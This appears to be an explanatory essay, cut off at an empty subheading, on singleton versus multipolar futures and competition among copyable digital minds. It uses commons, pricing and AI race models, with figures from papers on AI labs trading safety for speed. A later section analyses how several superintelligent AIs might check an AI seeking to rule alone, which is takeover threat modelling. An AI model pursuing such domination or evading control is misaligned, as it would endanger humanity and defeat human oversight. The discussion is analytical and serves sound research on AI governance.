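# Singleton and multipolar futures: how competition shapes the long run of a digital economy

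## Singletons, multipolar worlds and the digital economy

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, whether a government, a machine or a binding agreement. A multipolar world, such as the present one of sovereign states, has several independent powers and nothing above them that can bind them. Writers on the long-run future use the two terms to ask how much the distant future depends on what people do now. Intense competition among many powers might produce much the same result whatever anyone intended, while a single power could in principle choose a course and keep to it. Much of this writing assumes a digital economy, in which minds that run on computers do most of the work and anyone with the right hardware can copy them. These minds could be AI systems or emulated human brains, known as "uploads".

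### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the word "singleton" in a mailing-list post, while admitting that he still lacked a really good definition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) gives two criteria. The highest-level power must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

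A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. Bostrom also includes a world society coordinated by a shared moral code, without any government. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining. If the code prescribes enough of what people do, world society then acts in a coordinated way. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry, by Pablo, Leo and MichaelA (2021), loosely defines the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

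According to Bostrom, the candidates all share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each has a reason not to. A drawback of defining singletons so broadly is that the statement "a singleton can solve global coordination problems" becomes close to true by definition. Whether a given treaty or world body actually has this ability remains an open question. The word also doesn't imply approval, since singletons can be good, bad or neutral.

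### Why copying matters

Each human surgeon takes about three decades to raise and train, but a digital surgeon would need to be trained only once because it could then be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that fast and exact copying is among the most basic features of software, provided the hardware exists, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen in a fraction of one lifetime.

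*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) compares how fast humans and uploads can reproduce. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy is immediately an adult, so the population could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single uploaded worker would become more than a billion in 30 days.

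Hardware would run short long before that, and how fast factories can make more of it probably sets the more realistic pace. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes describes a thought experiment in which a machine duplicates people and the economy doubles every year or every month until it nears its limits. Expanding into space would not remove the constraint. Bostrom points out that even colonists travelling at the speed of light in every direction would add resources only polynomially, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

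Selection does not need a growing population, though. An owner with a fixed stock of machines can delete one mind and run a newer edition in its place, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push owners towards doing this very often. A variety of worker that started as one in a thousand and left 1 per cent more copies per generation than its rivals would make up half the population after about 700 generations. That would take more than 17,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but only a little over thirteen years with weekly replacement.

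Selection needs differences among the minds being copied, and Bostrom grants that error-correcting codes could reduce copying errors to almost nothing. But he expects new varieties to arise anyway, as minds learn, acquire new capacities or exchange components with one another. Designers can also produce variants on purpose, on a scale no biological species has faced.

### Number, intensity and level

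The number of actors, how hard they compete and what kind of thing is competing can vary separately, but people who worry about competition in such a world often conflate them.

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith declined to define competition but said it usually involves some search over competitors or strategies, selection among them, and scarcity. He did not list the number of actors. He was most interested in cases where winning today gives the winner more power to win tomorrow.

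The intensity of competition is the share of its future resources an actor loses by choosing something other than the most competitive option. If that option would leave a state with 100 units and the course it prefers would leave it with 95, the loss is 5 per cent. In a high-competition world the loss is large enough to force actors' choices, while in a low-competition world they can choose freely. There is no natural threshold between the two, because the dividing line depends on how much actors will give up for what they want.

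The intensity of competition also depends on the time horizon. A state that accepts growth of 4 per cent a year instead of 5, because its citizens want more leisure, will be about 38 per cent as rich after a century as it could have been. After a thousand years, it would be less than a hundredth of 1 per cent as rich. No economy could grow at such rates for a millennium, so the second figure only illustrates how differences in growth compound. Once growth ends, the outcome depends on whether richer neighbours can take what the slower-growing state still has.

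Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. An actor can lose its resources to rivals and die out, or it can keep what it has but control a shrinking share of the whole because others claim everything new. He considers the second a disaster too, because of the lost opportunity, but it may hardly count as pressure for a group that only wants to be left alone on its own territory.

Which of the two happens depends largely on defensive advantage, a condition in which holding resources is much easier than seizing them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the example of the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers from arable land on the major continents, but they could not reach the most remote islands before long-distance navigation, so the sea protected the islanders. The world had a great many societies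 at that time, yet the islanders faced almost no competition from farmers. By contrast, two superpowers in an arms race have little slack even though there are few actors.

Values may also affect intensity. The strategy-stealing assumption holds that actors with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith, who credits the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, imagines a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they make with them. The assumption fails if some values give their holders an advantage. Carlsmith's main example is power-maximising values, which treat growth and control of resources as ends in themselves. He calls actors with these values "locusts". A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which would make no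 sense to an actor that wanted to use the galaxy for something else.

States compete, and so do the firms inside them and the people inside the firms. Digital minds would add a level below the person. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads begin to hire outside modules for arithmetic, then for language, then for decisions about their own lives, because a specialised module does each job better. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose ground to those that do not. Competition then takes place between parts of minds, and minds with a human structure may not survive.

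A lack of competition at one level is little evidence of a lack of competition at others. A government can shield its citizens from competition with one another and still have to keep up with its neighbours. If the shielding makes it less productive, selection then acts among governments instead of among citizens. This is why Bostrom argues that only a singleton could keep evolution off an undesirable path.

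### Equilibrium, selection, path dependence and lock-in

A long-run equilibrium is a state that a civilisation reaches through competition and that no existing actor or newcomer can profitably disturb. Supermarket queues are a small-scale example. Shoppers join whichever queue looks shortest until the queues even out, and then neither a waiting customer nor a new one gains by choosing differently. The present is not a long-run equilibrium. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, but hardly any man does. Human desires formed under older conditions and have not caught up. An equilibrium may also fail to exist. Carlsmith doubts that any single ranking of competitiveness holds, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

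Selection can lead to an equilibrium even if nobody wants the result. For example, restaurants that cannot cover their rent close, so after ten years a street is full of restaurants that can, even if no owner ever changed a menu. Assadi interprets the spread of farming in the same way. Farmland fed more people per acre than foraging did, so farmers tended to win fights over land, although early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the foragers they replaced. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and that almost no one would have chosen, though such a future could turn out well.

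Path dependence means that the long-run outcome depends on the starting point or on early events. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but once a country's drivers have settled on one side, each of them has a strong reason to stay there. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a counterexample to a common objection to trying to improve the far future, which is that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough periods. The counterexample is space settlement. If defenders can easily hold a star system, the first owners could in principle keep theirs indefinitely, and even after trades and gifts, the final distribution of star systems would depend heavily on the initial one.

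Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions stays fixed for a very long time. On a small scale, a charity's founding deed can bind trustees to the purposes of someone who died two centuries ago, unless a court or regulator steps in. Lock-in is about how long an outcome lasts, while path dependence is about where it came from, so either can occur without the other. For example, competition could lock in a way of life that every starting point would have led to. According to Assadi, this might happen if technology eventually stops changing, because whatever practices are advantageous at that point may stay dominant for good.

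### Hard cases

A binding treaty between two powers creates a singleton if no one else has significant power and the treaty provides for its own enforcement against both signatories and newcomers. Bostrom lists a stable alliance of leading powers among the possible forms of a singleton. The two powers may keep separate governments, but the agreement is the highest authority. If either side can leave whenever it would benefit from leaving, the world is still multipolar, and the treaty only makes competition less intense while it lasts. The treaty must also cover enough, since a pact that only caps warheads falls well short of controlling the major features of the world. Assadi treats world government and strong coordination among states as separate categories but concedes that the boundary between them may be fuzzy. He cannot say whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles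 of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789, and a worldwide confederation on that model would be just as hard to classify.

A world government that allows markets is a singleton with competition inside it. Bostrom compares this to a liberal democracy, whose inhabitants pursue their own different goals. For Assadi, the important point is whether someone deliberately set up the competition for a purpose, as a legislature does when it opens an industry to new entrants. Firms in such a world may face ruinous competitive pressure even though the government faces none. The government remains a singleton only as long as it could tax, redirect or close the markets. If firms grow strong enough to dictate the law, the government fails Bostrom's test of control, even if it still has formal authority under its constitution.

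A singleton can exist without lock-in. Suppose an emperor of the world wants monuments, her heir wants forests and his heir wants war games. A single power always decides, with no outside rival to limit it, but its goals change with each ruler. Assadi identifies this turnover, in which people die and their successors disagree with them, as a major reason why values change in human societies. He suggests that AI systems might end it, since they need not age and their operators could reset them after any drift. If the heirs instead divide the empire, the world becomes multipolar again. He notes that even a world state that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

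Bostrom holds that singletons can coexist, rather than form a multipolar world, if they are out of causal contact, meaning that nothing one of them does can ever affect another. Each is then supreme in its own domain. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Societies that can reach but not conquer one another form a multipolar world with a strong defensive advantage, and competition among them may be almost as weak as it would be under isolation. A society's classification can change as technology or the universe changes. Better ships brought the Andamanese within reach of farmers, and Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will permanently cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

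## The argument for acting on low-competition worlds

People who want to improve the long-run future have to plan without knowing whether it will be a high-competition or a low-competition world. A reader commenting on *Long Views Are Competitive*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, argued that they should focus on low-competition worlds because they have a chance to influence those. In a high-competition world, the reader wrote, "everything settles out in the same equilibrium, whatever we do now", or perhaps in one of a few largely similar equilibria.

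Doctors sometimes reason the same way. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, no test can distinguish them, and only the rarer one responds to treatment. If the treatment is harmless, the doctor should give it, even though the patient probably has the other disease.

### Hanson's advice

Hanson had just recommended something close to the opposite. He thinks every human decision involves both what we want and what we must accommodate. Rich people in mild surroundings can concentrate on the first, while people who are poor or in harsh surroundings must pay more attention to the second. He relied on this distinction in *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems". Because ems would be poor, he thought he could say a lot about their lives without knowing what they wanted.

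In his view, a long horizon has much the same effect as poverty. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours has to avoid falling off a cliff, but doesn't need to work or eat and can betray friends. Over a decade, the same person has to compete for jobs and maintain relationships. A nation getting through a two-year pandemic needn't worry much about heavy borrowing or lost schooling. Over a century, its debt, savings, fertility and institutions matter, especially relative to those of its rivals. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors can be fairly sure of surviving the year but is less likely to stay profitable for decades.

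Hanson therefore advises people who care about the distant future to pay more attention to competition than most people do. They should ask how it will limit them, what kinds of units will compete, which of these to ally with and how to win. He expects winning strategies to include some cooperation. He complains that most self-described long-term thinkers debate what they want and assume competition can be overruled. He suspects they talk about the long term mainly to signal their values to associates, but he names none of them and gives no evidence about their motives.

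The reader's argument defends these people better than the assumption Hanson attributes to them. They can concede that nobody will be able to control competition, and even that strong competition is likely, but still leave it out of their plans because nothing they do would matter if competition were strong.

The disagreement is therefore about whether it matters which competitor prevails. If all of them would end up living the same way, choosing one as an ally changes nothing in the long run. Hanson's post doesn't address this possibility.

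Part of the disagreement may be about timescale. Hanson's examples run for decades or a century, and a competitive world might take much longer to reach equilibrium. Making a nation richer for 200 years is worth something even if all nations eventually become alike, but how much that benefit counts depends on how long the equilibrium lasts. If a thousand years of transition came before a million years of equilibrium, the transition would make up about 0.1 per cent of the total.

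### The premises

The comment is very short and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody knows how competitive the long-run future will be.
2. Strong competition leads to one long-run outcome, or to several that are much alike.
3. Present acts cannot change that outcome.
4. Present acts can change the outcome in low-competition worlds.
5. Effort should go where it changes the outcome most.

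The first premise is the easiest to accept, because many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive today. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would spare them the costs of pollution. But he doubts that competition will stay this weak. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push people back to subsistence. Technology has also been changing too fast for selection to spread the practices that suit any one stage, and a slowdown would give selection more time. However, he suggests that some technologies could keep competition weak, since indefinite life extension could keep the same leaders in office and reliable lie detection might help rivals coordinate. He concludes that it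 is an open question whether competition will intensify.

Assadi also describes a way to quantify the uncertainty. He considers three things that could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among states and a strong defensive advantage. One can estimate the probability that each will be missing, given that the ones before it are missing, and multiply the three estimates. If nothing else could stop the pressure, the product is a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. For the product to reach 80 per cent, each estimate would have to be about 93 per cent.

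Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. A competitive world might have only one possible outcome under given conditions, while people today could still change those conditions. In a supermarket, for example, the queues even out whatever any one shopper does, but a manager who opens another till makes them all shorter. Premise 2 could also be false and premise 3 true, if competition had many possible outcomes and chance decided among them in a way that nobody could steer.

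The reader called the outcome a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Many situations have more than one equilibrium, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right. Calling an outcome an equilibrium is therefore no reason to think it is the only one, so premise 2 needs separate support from economics and the study of evolution.

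The argument also requires the outcomes to be "much alike" in whatever makes them good or bad. Assadi imagines competition making digital workers better at their jobs, perhaps by giving them more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. Two equilibria could have the same technology, output and wages, with contented workers in one and frightened workers in the other. An economist might reasonably classify them as the same outcome, but anyone who cares about the workers would not.

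Assadi himself has a doubt that resembles premise 3. It concerns "value erosion", AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe's term for the risk that competitive pressure permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could achieve. Assadi measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to prevent it, minus its probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. He expects this difference to be small compared with that for more acute risks, because value erosion is most worrying if decision-makers have little power to shape history, and in that case good decisions are unlikely to prevent it. He presents this as an intuition. It concerns only attempts to stop competitive pressure, whereas premise 3 covers every present act.

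Premise 4 requires both that competition be weak and that the effects of present acts last. Weak competition leaves actors free to choose, but those actors may live thousands of years from now and have no interest in what anyone wanted today.

### Weighing the two kinds of world

Premise 5 calls for a comparison of expected effects, which a simple formula can provide. Let q be the probability of a high-competition world. Let H be the effect of an act in a high-competition world and L its effect in a low-competition world, where the effect is how much better the long-run outcome is with the act than without it. Then:

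expected gain = q × H + (1 − q) × L

Suppose q, the probability of a high-competition world, is 0.8. An act worth 5 points in low-competition worlds and nothing in high-competition worlds has an expected gain of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. An act that takes the same resources but is worth 1.25 points, and only in high-competition worlds, has an expected gain of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0. The two acts are equally good because the second has a quarter of the effect but is four times as likely to matter.

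The break-even point moves quickly as q changes:

| Probability of high competition (q) | Expected gain from an act worth 5 points in low-competition worlds only | Points an act needs in high-competition worlds to equal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If convergence is complete, H is zero for every act, and the reader's conclusion follows for any q below 1. If it is incomplete, the conclusion depends on q. The reader began from someone "highly uncertain" about competition, which suggests a q near 0.5. At that level, low-competition worlds deserve the attention as long as acts have larger effects there. At 0.95, the effects there have to be more than 19 times as large, and at 0.99 more than 99 times. People who are confident that competition will be strong therefore need convergence to be nearly complete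 before they can accept the conclusion. They may have some reason to expect this, since stronger competition leaves less room for variety, but even a little remaining influence in high-competition worlds could be enough to make those worlds the better focus.

The middle column of the table shows that at a q of 0.99, an act worth 5 points in low-competition worlds has an expected gain of only 0.05. Such an act may still be the best available way to influence the long run, but the same money might do more good if spent on something with a reliable benefit now, such as treating a disease. The argument only helps in choosing among attempts to shape the long-run future. It does not show that any of them is worth making.

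Few real acts work in only one kind of world. With q at 0.8, an act worth 3 points in low-competition worlds and 0.6 points in high-competition worlds has an expected gain of 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08. That is slightly better than the expected gain of 1 from the act worth 5 points in low-competition worlds and nothing in high-competition worlds. So even if the largest effects are all in low-competition worlds, someone who considers only those worlds can pick the wrong act.

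Studying competition, as Hanson recommends, may be an act of this mixed kind. Applying the reader's argument requires estimates of q, H and L, which all depend on how competition works. Someone who fully accepts the argument could still start by following part of Hanson's advice.

A fuller version of the formula would have a term for each level of competition, including middling levels at which actors are under pressure but still have some choice. It would also allow q to vary, because some acts, such as founding a world government, would change q.

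### Influence is not likelihood or merit

Someone can work on low-competition worlds while thinking there is only a 20 per cent chance of getting one. The risk is that planning for weak competition leads them to expect it, which is the habit Hanson complains about.

The reader's argument also leaves open whether low competition would be good. It would apply equally if a singleton were worse than the competition it replaced, and it gives people no reason to bring about a low-competition world. Bostrom's case for a singleton, by contrast, depends on what competition would produce. If unguided evolution leads to disaster by default, which he sees no strong reason to believe or to doubt, people have a reason to bring about such a world.

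Some low-competition worlds would be terrible. Assadi warns that steps towards a world government increase the risk of global tyranny, and he quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a tyranny might last. A worldwide totalitarian state would have no outside society for comparison, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Preventing such a regime would count as an effect in a low-competition world just as much as building a good society.

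Greater influence also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose a well-meant act has a 60 per cent chance of making a low-competition world 5 points better and a 40 per cent chance of making it 5 points worse. The act improves such a world by 1 point on average. If q, the probability of high competition, is 0.8, its overall expected gain is 0.2 points. An act that improves high-competition worlds by only 0.25 points has the same expected gain.

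## How outcomes change with the number of actors

Anyone who wants to act on low-competition worlds needs a way to recognise them. The number of actors is the easiest feature to observe, and a world of three powers sounds less competitive than one of three thousand. Economists have worked out how much the number matters in several simple games, and the effect ranges from large to almost none.

### Sharing a resource

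Suppose n villagers graze animals on a common pasture. Each villager chooses an effort x, the number of animals to keep, and X is the total for the village. Each animal yields A − X, because the grass gets thinner as the herd grows. A villager therefore earns:

x(A − X)

One more animal brings in A − X but lowers the yield of each of the villager's own x animals by one, a loss of x. The villager stops adding animals when the gain equals the loss, so A − X = x. All n villagers face the same condition, so they choose the same x, and the total X is nx. Substituting gives x = A/(n+1). The yield per animal is also A/(n+1), so each villager earns A²/(n+1)² and the village earns n times that.

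A single owner of the pasture would maximise X(A − X). The best herd is A/2, which earns A²/4. Dividing the village's earnings by the owner's gives the share of the greatest possible joint gain that survives:

4n/(n+1)²

With A = 12, a single owner keeps 6 animals and earns 36. Two villagers keep 4 each and earn 32 between them, or 89 per cent of the maximum. Five keep 2 each and earn 20 in total, or 56 per cent. Total earnings fall because each added animal lowers the yield of other villagers' animals, and its owner doesn't bear that loss. Once n is large, doubling it roughly halves total earnings.

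In the formula, n is the number of independent decision-makers. A hundred copies of a digital worker count as one actor if they all take orders from one owner, and as a hundred if each keeps its own earnings.

The number of actors, n, can also grow as newcomers enter. According to *Harvesting the Commons*, if anyone can enter for a small fixed cost, then as that cost approaches zero, the number of users tends to infinity and their total gain tends to zero. In the example, 5 villagers enter if entry costs 4, 11 if it costs 1, and 119 if it costs 0.01. A digital economy could also move towards many actors and little total gain if copying costs little and the copies act for themselves.

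A pasture can be ruined without intense competition, though, since each villager may lose only a modest share of their earnings by holding back. If one villager cuts back to an equal share of the ideal herd while the others carry on, that villager loses 6 per cent of their earnings when there are two villagers and 20 per cent when there are ten. The loss never reaches 25 per cent, however many villagers there are. A hundred villagers destroy 96 per cent of the joint gain because one villager's restraint does so little for the pasture, even though each could bear the loss from some restraint.

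### Competing on quantity or price

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed firms that each choose how much to produce. If the market price is a − Q, where Q is total output, and each unit costs c to make, a firm producing q units earns q(a − c − Q). With A = a − c, this is the villager's problem, so n firms together earn 4n/(n+1)² of a monopolist's profit.

Overgrazing destroys value, but when firms produce more, buyers get more goods at a lower price. The last column below adds the buyers' gain, which is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

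| Number of actors | Share of the greatest joint gain that villagers or firms keep | Share of the greatest total gain that firms and buyers receive together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 56% | 97% |
| 10 | 33% | 99% |
| 100 | 4% | over 99.9% |

The same algebra implies that adding actors is bad for a pasture but good for a market. Whether a multipolar world would be worse than a singleton therefore depends partly on who else is affected by what the powers do to one another.

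Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, objected that firms often choose prices rather than quantities. Suppose two firms sell identical goods that cost 6 each to make, and either could supply the whole market. If one charges 10, the other can charge 9.99 and take every customer. The undercutting stops only when the price reaches 6 and neither firm makes a profit, and adding more firms doesn't change this result.

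Bertrand's result no longer holds if buyers prefer one seller or if neither firm can supply everyone, and firms then keep some profit. Copies of the same software are about as close to identical as goods can get, but a shortage of hardware would limit how many customers one seller could take from another.

### Repeated play and patience

Firms that meet again can punish undercutting. Suppose n equal firms agree to charge the monopoly price and split the monopoly profit M, so each earns M/n per period. If any firm undercuts, all of them charge cost price from then on. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period. Keeping the agreement is worth M/n ÷ (1 − δ). Breaking it is worth M once and nothing afterwards. The agreement can therefore hold if:

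δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, ten need 0.9 and a hundred need 0.99. Three or more villagers need less patience than the same number of firms. A villager who cheats gains less than a firm that cheats, because no villager can take the whole pasture by adding a few animals. If the villagers threaten to return to overgrazing if anyone cheats, the minimum discount factor is (n+1)²/(n²+6n+1), which is about 0.75 for ten villagers and 0.96 for a hundred.

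Digital actors might have much higher discount factors than today's people or firms, because they need not age and could react quickly. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, firms that change prices once a year have a discount factor of about 0.95, which is high enough for up to 20 of them to sustain the monopoly price. If they could all detect and answer a price cut within a day, up to about 7,300 firms could sustain it.

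But some digital minds might have very short futures. A worker whose owner replaces it every week, as in the earlier example, would have little reason to protect next month's cooperation. Even a 10 per cent chance of replacement each week caps the weekly discount factor at 0.9, which limits the number of cooperating rivals to ten. If the owners make the decisions, their time horizons matter instead of the workers'.

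Patient actors can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. Pricing at cost forever remains an equilibrium at any discount factor, since no firm gains by being the only one to raise its price. Rivals must also notice cheating before they can punish it. If the cooperating actors are sellers, their buyers would be better off if the agreement collapsed.

### Races to build AI

Repetition doesn't help in a race that happens only once, as a race to settle space might. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability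 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

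Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at full enmity:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

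A larger µ means that skill counts for more and skimping on safety helps a team less. A team that drops all its precautions can make up the whole gap between the worst possible team and the best when µ is 1, but only a quarter of it when µ is 4.

Adding teams increases the risk in every case in the table, but there are exceptions outside it. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

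Knowing about rivals can be dangerous because a leader who sees a close competitor cuts precautions to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases, but the order of the other two can reverse when enmity and µ are both low.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Teams choose a safety level once and can't react to what others do. All teams have the same level of enmity toward each other, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The paper suggests adding uncertain information about capability and a race that unfolds over time. It also notes that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium, which the model does not allow.

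### Newer race models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

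*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect in a model where each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. With three labs, it falls to 6 per cent if a common rule makes them all spend the same share of their computing power this way, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The common rule therefore reduces the risk by 69 percentage points, compared with 22 for going from three labs to two.

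These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that three labs would race at full speed. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. The main version of the model divides a given hazard among the labs, so adding a lab affects risk only by changing how the labs behave. When each lab adds its own hazard, total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases he calculated.

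In this model, more patient labs are only slightly more willing to delay. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, out of a total of about 1.39 in the full-speed race. Labs that did not discount the future would still require a reduction of at least 0.075, because most of the pressure comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival. Each lab fixes its research share for the whole race, so rivals cannot respond to its restraint with restraint of their own later.

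Patience matters more when rivals can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Both risk a disaster whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. Racing at full speed is an equilibrium when the hazard is low. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one in which the leader waits for the threshold to catch up with its capability. At intermediate hazard levels, both equilibria are possible. Greater patience, meaning a lower discount rate, favours waiting.

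There are two firms throughout, so their number can't explain the change from racing to restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also has only two players, and its outcome still changes. If each player can only be always safe or always unsafe, the outcome depends on the maximum risk that an unsafe player loses its own winnings. When that risk is below about 52 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and in between either outcome can last.

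Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous. The findings probably differ because seeing a close rival only gives actors a reason to hurry when they choose once, but also lets them reward restraint when they can adjust their choices.

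Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that competing firms release AI too early when moving first brings an advantage, but may also wait too long so they can learn from a rival's experience.

### Several powers as protection

The race models compare the risks of developing powerful AI, but the number of actors may have a different effect once such systems exist. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, tentatively concludes that several superintelligent AIs would be safer for humanity than one.

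Some writers imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and these writers think people would be more likely to survive.

Whether that is right depends on how many allies humanity needs. If each AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and one aligned AI among ten is enough, the probability of survival rises from 10 per cent with a single AI to 65 per cent with ten. If at least three in ten must be aligned, it falls to 7 per cent with ten AIs and is close to zero in a very large population, because the aligned share settles near a tenth. Independence is doubtful if developers use similar methods, since a flaw in one AI would then probably appear in the others.

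Their other argument is that weak parties can gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international relations. Suppose three powers hold 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the votes in a council that decides by majority. Any two of them form a majority, so the smallest is as useful a partner as either of the others. If a single power held the other 90 per cent, the small one would have no influence. But this protection depends on the voting rule and disappears if the large powers can seize what the small one has.

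Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that having many powers can discourage attempts at domination. An AI that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival. If it had an independent 70 per cent chance of beating each one, it would have only a 17 per cent chance of beating five. It would also face more possible attackers, which gives it a reason to spend its effort on defence.

They acknowledge that several powers could fight long wars in which humans are casualties. If such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer. They also do not recommend starting more AI projects. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems, or to detect and disable dangerous ones. It is consistent to want few competitors during the race and several powers after it, though it is hard to see how to get from one to the other.

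### Count and rules

The number of actors matters most when each ignores the harm it does to others and nothing makes it take that harm into account. Changing the rules can remove this effect completely. For example, the village could charge A/2 per animal and return the money in equal shares. If A = 12, the charge is 6. Five villagers then keep an average of 1.2 animals each, so the herd is 6 and the village earns the full 36. With a hundred villagers, the same charge would also bring the village's earnings to 36.

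Sharing profits can also make AI races safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that, in an existing race model, firms can in theory reach full safety if they agree to share profits before there is a clear leader, and that every firm would be better off.

Other effects do depend on the number of actors, even under fixed rules. With more rivals, firms need more patience to sustain a price agreement, and a would-be ruler has more opponents to defeat. But even two firms can compete away all their profit, and thousands of patient firms might keep theirs. The number of powers is therefore poor evidence of whether a world is highly competitive unless we also know whether they can observe one another, respond in time and enforce a common rule. Enforcement is the hardest of these in a multipolar world, because the village's charge works only if someone can collect it from every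 villager.

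## Wages and ownership when workers can be copied

A labour market where workers are easy to copy works like the common pasture, where newcomers keep arriving as long as they can earn more than it costs them to enter. Suppose a digital accountant costs 1 unit a day to run, including rent for its hardware, and clients pay 10 a day for its work. Anyone who runs another copy gains 9 a day. Each new copy lowers the wage slightly, but copying stays profitable until the wage has fallen to 1. Below that, copies cost more than they earn, and their owners start switching them off.

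### How the surplus disappears

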